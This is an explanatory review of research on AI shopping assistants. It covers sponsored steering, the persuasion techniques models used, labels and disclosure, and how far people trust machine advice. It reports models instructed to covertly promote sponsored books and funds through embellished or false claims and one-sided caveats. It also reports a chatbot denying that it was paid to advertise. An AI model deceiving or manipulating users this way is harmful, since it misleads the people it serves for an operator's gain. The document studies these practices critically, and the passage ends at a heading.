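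The test is closer to what a travel site or a shop could do with a model it rents through an API. Such a company chooses the system prompt and may earn more from some suppliers than others. Wu and colleagues argue that each company should have to show that its chatbot puts users first, since a model's behaviour depends so much on the prompt.

The test's percentages are a poor forecast for such a site for several reasons. The model chose between two flights, while a real customer might see thirty. One flight cost about twice as much as the other, and an operator that wanted to keep its customers would probably promote something with a smaller markup. The regression suggests that models would favour a sponsor more often if the extra cost were smaller, so real steering could happen more often but cost each customer less. In the trials without reasoning, the prompt also told the model to add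 nothing to its suggestion, so it could not mention the cheaper flight or disclose the sponsorship, either of which it might have done in a full answer.

The models had no search tools or memory, and each test was a single exchange. In a longer conversation, a customer could ask whether there was anything cheaper. The experiments also don't show whether real customers would accept the suggestion, which would need to be tested with people.

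### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the flight test on the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5 models as of early December 2026. The newest models in the reproduction were open ones from the first half of the year, such as Qwen3.6-35B, which suggested the sponsored flight in 73% of trials. A model may also change while keeping its name. GPT-4o suggested the sponsored flight less often in the reproduction than Maier and colleagues had expected from the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in between.

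The closest evidence on GPT-6 is Li's September experiment, in which GPT-6 Sol's recommendations changed only when the instruction said explicitly how to slant the question. The experiment's milder instruction never asked the model to favour a product, so it was a much gentler test than the flight test. The result fits the view that an explicit instruction has more effect than a mention of money. The low sensitivity to commission in the flight test also suggests this.

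A good result for Claude on one test didn't predict how a later version would do on a different one. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the sponsored flight to poorer and wealthier customers at almost the same rate, 27% and about 29%. In Mireshghallah's experiments without a sponsor, the later Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest difference by wealth of all 13 agents. The tests differ too much to show that Claude got worse, since one gave the model a line about the customer's job and the other a whole inbox. Even so, an operator would need to test the version it plans to use, with its own system prompt and the customer data the assistant will see.

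## What sponsored steering does to people's choices

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether 2,012 American e-book readers would accept sponsored suggestions. The three Princeton researchers ran two online experiments in January and February 2026. They preregistered both, filing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

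### Choosing a free book

Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Because of a logistical problem, participants later received the price of the book in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment. One group used an ordinary search page. The others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2), all of which now have successors.

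For each search, the assistant's software retrieved the five closest matches and picked one at random as the sponsored book. On the search page, two in every ten books were sponsored. Because sponsored books were chosen at random, they were no better or worse than the rest on average, so participants who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Salvi and colleagues compared five versions of the shop:

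- **Search placement:** the sponsored books came first on each page of results, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** the sponsored book came first in a row of five, and every book had its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the layout was the same, but the model wrote the descriptions. Its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship.
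- **Persuasion with a label:** participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the prompt also told the model to avoid raising suspicion and to keep its descriptions about equally long.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% |
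| Chat placement | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% |

The design separates the effect of chatting from the effect of persuasion. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that put the sponsored book first raised the share of sponsored choices by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it another 34.4 points, to 61.2%. If 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, persuasion changed the choice of about half of the other 80% ((61.2 − 20)/80 ≈ 0.52), and concealed persuasion changed the choice of about a quarter of that 80%.

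The chat placement and persuasion versions also differed in who wrote the descriptions. A version with neutral descriptions written by the model would have isolated the effect of the instruction to persuade. It would probably have given a similar result to chat placement, because neutral descriptions should not favour a book that the software picked at random.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen with search placement. That comparison makes conversational advertising look unusually powerful, because the 22.4% rate for search placement isn't distinguishable from chance. Real search advertising probably has a larger effect, since advertisers pay a lot for the top of a results page and choose which searches to appear in. Chat placement is a better comparison, and persuasion still more than doubled the rate seen there.

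The stakes were also low. The book was free, the session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. A parent about to spend 900 euros on a laptop has more reason to read reviews first. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote only products that suit the user, which might work better.

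Finally, the models were instructed to sell, and the prompt assured them that participants had "fully consented to being deceived". The 61.2% therefore shows what happens when an assistant follows an aggressive sales instruction, not how often assistants do so. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more reluctant models in the flight test, had the highest rate here, at 67.9%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 47.6%. With only about 80 people per model, these differences could be due to chance.

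### How the models persuaded people

Two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. The team then used three newer models to check all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion versions for these techniques, and counted a technique only if all three models detected it. The models' labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 75 descriptions.

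The table shows the seven techniques with reported gaps in the ordinary persuasion version. A positive number means the technique was more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others, and a negative number means it was less common.

| Technique | What the model does | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Uses superlatives and emotional language | +96 |
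| Personalisation | Ties the book to tastes the user has mentioned | +65 |
| Embellishment | Claims critical acclaim that the catalogue can't confirm | +43 |
| Social proof | Uses popularity or ratings as a selling point | +33 |
| Hard fabrication | Makes a claim that the catalogue contradicts | +3 |
| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings | −55 |
| Understated description | Gives a flat line that reads like a genre label | −42 |

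The other four techniques are unfavourable comparison with another book, unverifiable complaints, provably false criticism, and presenting the sponsorship itself as a mark of quality. Models occasionally used the last technique when the books carried labels. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

Salvi and colleagues then looked at which techniques were associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. Participants were 21 points more likely to choose one when the model added caveats to every book except the sponsored one than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the rival books and 12 for personalisation. Lavish praise had no measurable link with participants' choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it.

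The researchers conclude that the models persuaded people more by criticizing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. This is plausible but not established, because the models chose the techniques themselves. For example, if someone asks for a novel about beekeeping and only the sponsored book fits, caveats about the other four are justified, but the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book without them. Researchers would have to assign the techniques at random to settle the question.

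If the conclusion is right, checking an assistant's statements for accuracy would miss much of the steering. An assistant could correctly tell the parent that one laptop has a dim screen, another has a noisy fan and a third has a short warranty, but mention no drawback of the sponsor's laptop. An auditor would need to check whether the assistant scrutinizes every product equally.

When the prompt called for concealment, the models steered less strongly. The gap in caveats shrank from 55 points to 38, in personalisation from 65 to 33, and in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. People chose the sponsored book less often than under ordinary persuasion, but still about twice as often as chance would predict. Differences in technique statistically account for 57% of the drop.

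### Whether people noticed

After participants had chosen, Salvi and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Reported bias | Accuracy among those who reported it | Detection accuracy, all participants |
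|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

About one in nine people who used the search page reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books little better than chance, so roughly that many people may report bias whatever they have seen. With concealed persuasion, the share who reported bias wasn't clearly higher. But about two thirds of the books those people picked out were sponsored, so some of them had noticed something real.

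The question was about bias rather than advertising, so a participant in the labelled version could have seen every label and still thought the recommendations fair. The 35.1% therefore does not measure how many people saw the labels.

An earlier experiment shows that people can notice a product without recognising it as an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in a journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertising into ordinary answers. It guessed the user's interests from the conversation, randomly picked one of ten products for the current topic, and mentioned that product wherever it was relevant. The 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, a meal plan or a cover letter. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled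 ads, and a third saw ads with a "Sponsored" link. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used GPT-3.5, both now long out of date.

The chatbot mentioned advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many mistook them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed the chatbot had named the course providers Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources, so the answer seemed better researched to them.

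That mistake may explain the surprising finding that participants who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it more credible and more helpful than those who used it without ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may not be reliable, and it didn't appear with GPT-3.5. But it gives no sign that an operator would lose users' goodwill by running unlabelled ads, at least until someone tells users about them. When asked about advertising later in the survey, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

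People who became suspicious tended to ask the chatbot about it. About 18 participants in the labelled groups questioned it about the ads or asked it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A user who asks an assistant about its sponsors is relying on the same model and system prompt that produced the advertising.

### Labels and warnings

In the book experiment, the label and the advance warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. This reduction wasn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so a moderate benefit is quite possible. Even a reduction of 15.2 points would be less than half of the 34.4 points that persuasion had added. Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February,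 so the two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the label.

These results suggest that people registered the label without using it to judge the chatbot's arguments. A label can show the parent that a laptop is sponsored, but not that the sponsorship is also why the other four have dull descriptions. The models didn't tone down their persuasion when the books were labeled, so the label had to counteract the same sales pitch.

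Tang and colleagues used a less prominent label, a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an ad. About half of the participants shown the label didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked on it to see why they were getting the ad. Participants in the labelled groups still trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions, but the study didn't measure whether labels change what people buy.

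A label also affects where people want an ad to appear. For *LLMAdBench*, researchers took 258 conversations, each with one answer and one matching ad, and tested the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, and after it. Annotators compared two of these positions at a time on six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. With six pairs of positions, six questions, and versions with and without a label, this gives 258 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 18,576 judgments.

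The researchers turned the judgments into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a position would get 0.25 if people had no preference. Leaving aside ties and the order in which people saw the two versions, the chance that position A beats position B is

P(A beats B) = *v_A* / (*v_A* + *v_B*)

where *v* is the score. These are the reported scores:

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
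|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Without a label, readers would prefer an ad late in the answer to one before the answer about 73% of the time. With a label, they preferred the ad after the answer, which is roughly where ChatGPT puts its ads. That position also scored highest for likelihood of a click, so an operator that labels its ads has little reason to put them inside the answer. An operator that doesn't label them faces a conflict, because readers preferred the ad inside the answer but were less likely to click on it there.

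People also tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice. An operator that chose ad positions only by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the ads that are easiest to mistake for advice. The annotators knew they were comparing ads and only stated their preferences; the study recorded no purchases. They never compared a labelled ad with an unlabelled one, so the scores don't show that people prefer unlabelled ads.

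### Whether steering left people worse off

A sponsored book may still be a good choice. To find out how much participants valued the book they chose, Salvi and colleagues offered them one dollar instead of it. In the persuasion version, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% in the search version and 30.3% in the chat placement version. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. Participants were also about equally confident in every version that the book suited them, and they rated the experience of using the chatbots slightly higher than that of using the search page.

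Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had genuinely convinced participants. The figures make it unlikely that steered participants valued their books much less than the others did. But the offer came minutes after the sales pitch, before anyone had started reading. A persuasive description can make people value a book more even if they won't enjoy it. A better test would be to ask participants a month later whether they had finished their books.

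The offer was also an insensitive test because most participants didn't want any of the books very much, so they had little to lose from a poor recommendation. About two thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost several dollars, and in a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. The sponsored book was also one of the five closest matches to the request, which limited how bad it could be.

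The researchers then revealed which books had a sponsor and repeated the offer. In the persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five switched the other way. The share who kept the book fell by 5.2 points. It fell by almost the same amount in the labelled and concealed versions, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. So at least some people felt that the steering had led them to a book they didn't want, or disliked the manipulation enough to give up the book. Participants in the labelled version already knew which books had sponsors, so they apparently learned something more from the explanation of the experiment.

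Steering may also lead people to pay more. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. There was no sponsor. When one participant wanted a black T-shirt, the customised chatbot suggested investing "just a bit more" in one that would last longer.

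People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who used search, but the products they bought had no better Amazon ratings. The increase was largest with the customised version, at more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. Writing about the experiment on the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to wording and partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search favours best-sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. This fits the evidence that models favour well-known brands even when no one has paid for it, and means that an assistant can raise a shopper's bill without a sponsor.

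Participants lost real money, since they could have kept what they spent. It is less clear whether they got something in return, because an Amazon rating is a rough measure of quality. A T-shirt that lasts twice as long as another may have the same 4.4 stars. With about 66 people per group, the size of the increase in spending is also uncertain. Chatbot users still spent more, even though they reported less trust than search users and found the task harder.

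The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which one option was always worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people invest in one of two funds that followed the same fictitious share index. They ran it online in April and May 2026. Each participant first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose a fund. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. If the participant invested *x* units per period, the final values were

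A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*

B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

where *G* is the growth of the index, which was the same for both funds. A is therefore better if *x* is 66 or less, and B if it is 67 or more, whatever the market does. Someone who invests 45 units gets 39.13*G* from A and 37.83*G* from B. Nobody could have a good reason to prefer B in that case, unlike with books or T-shirts.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Others had to consult an adviser, which promoted one of the funds at random. For some, the adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and for others it was another participant who earned a commission if they chose the promoted fund. This is how many people then chose the better fund:

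| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by about 29 percentage points. The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. In a smaller test, people who said they were professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but were still less persuasive. Humans and the chatbot used similar arguments, such as pointing to the fees, though the chatbot's replies tended to be longer.

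Disclosure again made no detectable difference. Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on which fund they chose, but they didn't know which fund earned it. This disclosure is less informative than a label on the sponsored product because it doesn't tell people which recommendation to doubt. Still, many real disclosures, such as a notice that a website may earn a commission, are about as vague.

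The sums at stake were again small. With average growth, choosing the wrong fund cost a participant less than 9 pence, so few people had much reason to work through the fees. For someone who invested all 100 units, the wrong fund paid 2.2% less, which would be about €1,100 on a pension of €50,000. People might check the figures more carefully for that amount, but real investors also face more than two funds and more complicated fees.

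The chatbot was able to identify the better fund. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better for 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts, it was right 99% of the time. Yet averaged over the two directions, 61% of people chose the better fund with the neutrally presented chatbot, slightly fewer than the 64% who did so with no advice.

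## How far people trust recommendations from machines

Many participants in Greubel and colleagues' experiment chose the worse fund after a chatbot promoted it. They relied on the chatbot, but they may not have trusted it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on research about how people work with machines to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. The most important thing for users is that they follow good advice and ignore bad advice. Studies often measure trust, reliance, or how well reliance matches the quality of the advice, and then draw conclusions about one of the others.

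### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, for example, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people rate their confidence in a statistical model from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). Such ratings are easy to collect, but people risk nothing by giving a high one.

To measure reliance, researchers can let people choose whose judgement to use, or measure how far advice moves an estimate. In the second method, a person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice (WOA) is

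WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a parent thinks a decent student laptop costs 600 euros, an AI assistant estimates 900, and the parent settles on 720. The weight the parent gave the advice is (720 − 600)/(900 − 600) = 0.40. A weight of 0 would mean the parent ignored the advice, and 1 would mean the parent adopted it completely. The formula requires numerical estimates, so it suits a price or a forecast better than a choice among five laptops.

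How much weight the advice deserves depends on its accuracy. If the person's errors and the adviser's errors are unrelated and average out to zero, with variances σ_p² and σ_a², a weight of *w* gives the final estimate an error variance of (1 − *w*)²σ_p² + *w*²σ_a². This is smallest when

*w* = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_a²)

Someone whose adviser is equally accurate should therefore give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8. In practice, people move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

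When advice concerns a choice rather than a number, researchers can compare how often people follow good and bad advice. In the fund experiment, most people followed the chatbot in both cases. With perfect judgement, they would have followed it only when it promoted the better fund. Researchers can't make this comparison using logs of real conversations, because the logs record what users typed next but seldom what they believed or bought.

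### Giving up on algorithms that make mistakes

The best-known experiments on this subject predate ChatGPT and used simple statistical models. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people in a university laboratory to play an admissions officer and predict how successful business students had been. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Each participant first saw how well the model did on 15 students, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

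The largest of the five studies had 1,036 online participants, who predicted where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the original data, gives the number of people who bet on the model in each group:

| What participants saw first | Bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Their own results | 60% |
| The model's results | 44% |
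| Both | 42% |

The model's average error was about half that of the participants, and betting on it would have earned them 49 cents on average instead of 30. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one of four studies.

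The re-analysis confirms the arithmetic but isn't a new test of the effect, since it uses the same participants. The 1,036-person study repeated one with 410 people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger study because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the effect appeared again.

Participants in these experiments learned the right answer after every practice prediction. Shoppers seldom get such feedback. The parent who buys the recommended laptop won't find out how long the other four would have lasted, so an assistant can give mediocre advice for years without triggering this kind of aversion. A wrong price or a discontinued model is easier to notice than mediocre advice.

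Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people also accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output slightly. The "More like this" button in ChatGPT's shopping research gives users some of this control. The button may improve the results, but it could also make people more willing to accept them even if they don't improve.

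### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. The advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so they could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. People gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm:

| Task | Participants | Weight if from an algorithm | Weight if from people |
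|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photo | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

For the photo, the difference of 0.15 equals 0.42 standard deviations (*d* = 0.42). This means that a random person from the algorithm group would give the advice more weight than a random person from the other group roughly 62% of the time. The effect is real but moderate, and it surprised specialists. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating task, the researchers expected people to give less weight to the algorithm's advice than to advice from other people.

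Logg and colleagues then repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. Given a choice between the model and another participant, 88% bet on the model. When the alternative was their own judgement, 66% did. In the corresponding group of Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study, 54% chose the model. The two papers are therefore compatible. People are fairly willing to use an algorithm before they have seen it fail, especially if the alternative is a stranger's opinion, and less willing afterwards.

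People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier guesses, and the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. If the guesses were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, the best weights would be 314/315, or almost 1, for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. By that standard, participants underused both kinds of advice, especially the algorithm's.

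Logg and colleagues found that 70 American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who gave it more weight.

### Practical goods and pleasurable ones

All of these tasks had a right answer, even the dating task, in which participants predicted a stranger's taste rather than their own. A recommendation for a novel or a restaurant depends on what the user will enjoy, and people may think machines are worse at judging that.

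Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, summarise experiments with more than 3,000 participants on when people prefer recommendations from an AI or a human. In one experiment, people tasted one of two identical chocolate cakes, believing that an AI had selected the ingredients for one and a human chocolatier for the other. They rated the AI's cake as less tasty but healthier. (The sample was 144 people, according to Melnick (2020), in *Word-of-machine effect with recommendation engines*.) In another experiment, people imagined buying a winter coat. The more they cared about practical features such as breathability, the more they preferred help from an AI, and the more they cared about sensory ones such as the type of fabric, the more they preferred a human. But when people wanted a recommendation matched to their own unique tastes, they preferred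 a human for both practical and pleasurable goods.

Longoni and Cian stress that these preferences come from a popular belief about machines that may be false. The belief is also easy to change. In one experiment, 299 people read about a recipe app with an AI chef. After a chatbot asked them to consider that the AI might be good at things they didn't expect, they had a higher opinion of its recommendations, even for taste and aroma. An operator could use the same technique to raise trust in an assistant without improving its recommendations.

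Follow-up studies have reproduced parts of the pattern. In three experiments, *Influence of human versus AI recommenders* found that ordinary consumers' recommendations were more persuasive than an AI's for pleasurable products, but about as persuasive for practical ones. This supports the claim that people resist AI recommendations for pleasurable products, but not the claim that they prefer them for practical ones.

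Mazzù, Andria and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products*, used a related distinction between products that people can assess before buying and those they can judge only through use. People were more inclined to follow an AI than a human expert for the first kind, but there was no difference for the second. When the researchers described the human as exceptionally experienced and reputable, the AI lost its advantage for the first kind, and people were more inclined to follow the human for the second.

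The two research teams also disagree about combining humans with AI. Longoni and Cian found that an AI working alongside a human did as well as a human alone. In Mazzù and colleagues' experiments, for products people could assess in advance, they rated a top expert combined with an AI below either one alone. A shop that advertises human involvement in its AI recommendations may therefore gain less trust than it hopes.

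### Pooling the results

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, helps to explain why the findings vary so much. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) if they considered it more capable than humans at a task and the task didn't seem to need personalising. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task where people prefer AI. They would probably prefer a human's help with choosing a present for a grandfather.

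*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 effects from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people were slightly averse to it (*d* = −0.21), but the aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. Aversion may have declined because people got used to AI, because AI improved, or because researchers now study different uses of it. In any case, the older experiments are not a sound basis for assuming that shoppers today will be reluctant to follow an assistant.

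### Search engine or language model

Much of this research tested advice given as a number or a product name, whereas an assistant can answer a complicated question in fluent prose. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects a purchase decision. The researchers recruited 90 Americans online to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five rounds, participants compared two SUVs and had to find the one with more cargo space for its length.

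Participants were randomly assigned to use either a search engine based on Bing or a tool based on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 tool answered in prose and had no memory of earlier questions. Participants had to search at least once for each pair of vehicles and could search up to ten times.

The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, though the task required the figure with the seats down. An error like this can reverse the answer. Suppose one SUV has 90 cubic feet of cargo space and is 16 feet long, and another has 63 cubic feet and is 15 feet long. Their ratios of cargo space to length are 5.6 and 4.2, so the first is better. If the tool gives only 47 cubic feet for the first, its ratio drops to 2.9 and the second appears better.

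| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the first four pairs of vehicles, people who used the language model took half as long, with no detectable loss of accuracy. On the fifth pair, more than half of them chose the wrong vehicle.

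Of the 51 people who used the tool, 30 asked it a single question about the fifth pair of vehicles, and all 30 chose the vehicle its answer supported. The answer was wrong for 23 of them and right for the other seven. Most of the 23 had pasted the instructions into the tool, while the seven had reworded them, so a small difference in phrasing affected who got the right answer. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly low for a large SUV.

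Reliance therefore didn't track quality at all on this pair. Stated trust didn't either, since users of the language model rated their results as reliable as users of the search engine rated theirs. This fits the earlier finding that people give up on algorithms after seeing them err. Here users couldn't tell that the algorithm had erred, so they had no reason to lose confidence in it. The tool had also usually been right on the first four pairs, which is what users of a mostly reliable assistant would see.

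Participants earned a flat four dollars, so checking earned them nothing extra. But the people who used the search engine were paid the same way, and nearly all of them chose correctly. They may have done better because a page of specifications often states whether the seats are folded.

### Marking the uncertain figures

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to prompt users to check the tool's figures. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. When this probability was 50% or less for a measurement, the tool highlighted the figure in red. One version also highlighted figures with higher probabilities in green. The experiment used GPT-3, an older model, because token probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5.

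On the pair where the model was likely to make a mistake, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% with red and green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those whose first question covered the whole comparison, 2 of 19 people without highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 with it. People asked fewer follow-up questions when the tool's answer had been correct, so the colours led them to check roughly when they needed to.

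Colour highlighting had no statistically significant effect on how reliable people thought the tool was or how much they liked using it, though average satisfaction was slightly lower with it. An operator could therefore probably mark doubtful figures without losing much goodwill.

The experiment's setup favoured highlighting. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the last pair, so asking a second question usually produced the right answer. Even so, more than 40% of people chose the wrong vehicle. In ordinary use, a model can be confidently wrong and may repeat the mistake when asked again.

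Both models are long out of date. Current assistants search the web or a shop's own database, so they probably confuse cargo measurements less often. The experiments are better evidence about people than about models, and people may check recommendations even less if errors become rarer.

### Explanations, sources and manner

A good explanation could help a shopper notice that a recommendation doesn't fit their needs, but it could also make the recommendation more convincing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without making better decisions. There is some evidence that access to sources helps people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they give the answer little support. For example, three links under a laptop recommendation might reassure a shopper who opens none of them.

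A language model can change how much people rely on it by expressing uncertainty in words. ChatGPT instead often endorses a product in the first person, which might make users more likely to accept a choice that it wouldn't repeat two hours later. Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own choice first. This can reduce excessive reliance, but it takes effort, which many people use an assistant to avoid.

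*Influence of human versus AI recommenders* found that human-like features made an AI's recommendations for pleasurable products more effective. People found it easier to imagine what such an AI was thinking, which helped them relate the product to their own needs. The features gave the AI no extra knowledge of the product, so any additional reliance on it was not due to better advice.

A warm tone and personalized answers may matter less than they appear to. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied both features in an AI and measured how people's approval of an expert's position changed after they talked to it. In every version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection. But the experiment wasn't about shopping, where remembered facts such as a student's course and budget can improve a recommendation as well as make it more persuasive.

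The same experiment measured several kinds of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. The link was modest, with people one standard deviation higher on this trust scoring about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on reliance, after allowing for their initial views. People who knew more about AI also relied on it more, so teaching people about AI won't necessarily make them more cautious.

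### What people say and what they do

People's actions can show more or less trust than their answers do. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study, people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 3.34 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.83, yet 56% of them bet on themselves. *AI aversion or appreciation?* also found, across many studies, that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

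Shoppers in Zac and Gal's experiment reported trusting the chatbots less than ordinary search, but they spent more when using the chatbots. They had to buy something, and a person can doubt an assistant in general and still choose from its list.

Surveys of trust in AI shopping advice measure only what people say. This is a particular problem when they ask about advertising, because the question draws attention to the ads. Many participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment criticised the chatbot's advertising when the survey brought it up, but the unlabelled ads hadn't made GPT-4o seem less credible. Most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment didn't notice that the assistant was steering them, so people who sincerely intend to distrust biased advice may still be influenced by it.

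A survey that asks people how far they trust an assistant would be more useful if it also tested how they act. After answering, they would use an assistant that sometimes recommends a clearly unsuitable product, such as a laptop over their budget. Researchers could then count how often the people who said they distrusted the assistant accepted the bad recommendation.

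## Labels, company rules and law

People often don't notice when an assistant steers them, so a protection that relies on users being suspicious will fail many of them. Companies can set rules for themselves, operators can label paid content, researchers can build software that looks for hidden ads, and governments can pass laws. Each of these works against only some failures. For example, a promise to keep ads out of answers doesn't remove a preference for Dell that a model learned in training.

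### OpenAI's promise about ads

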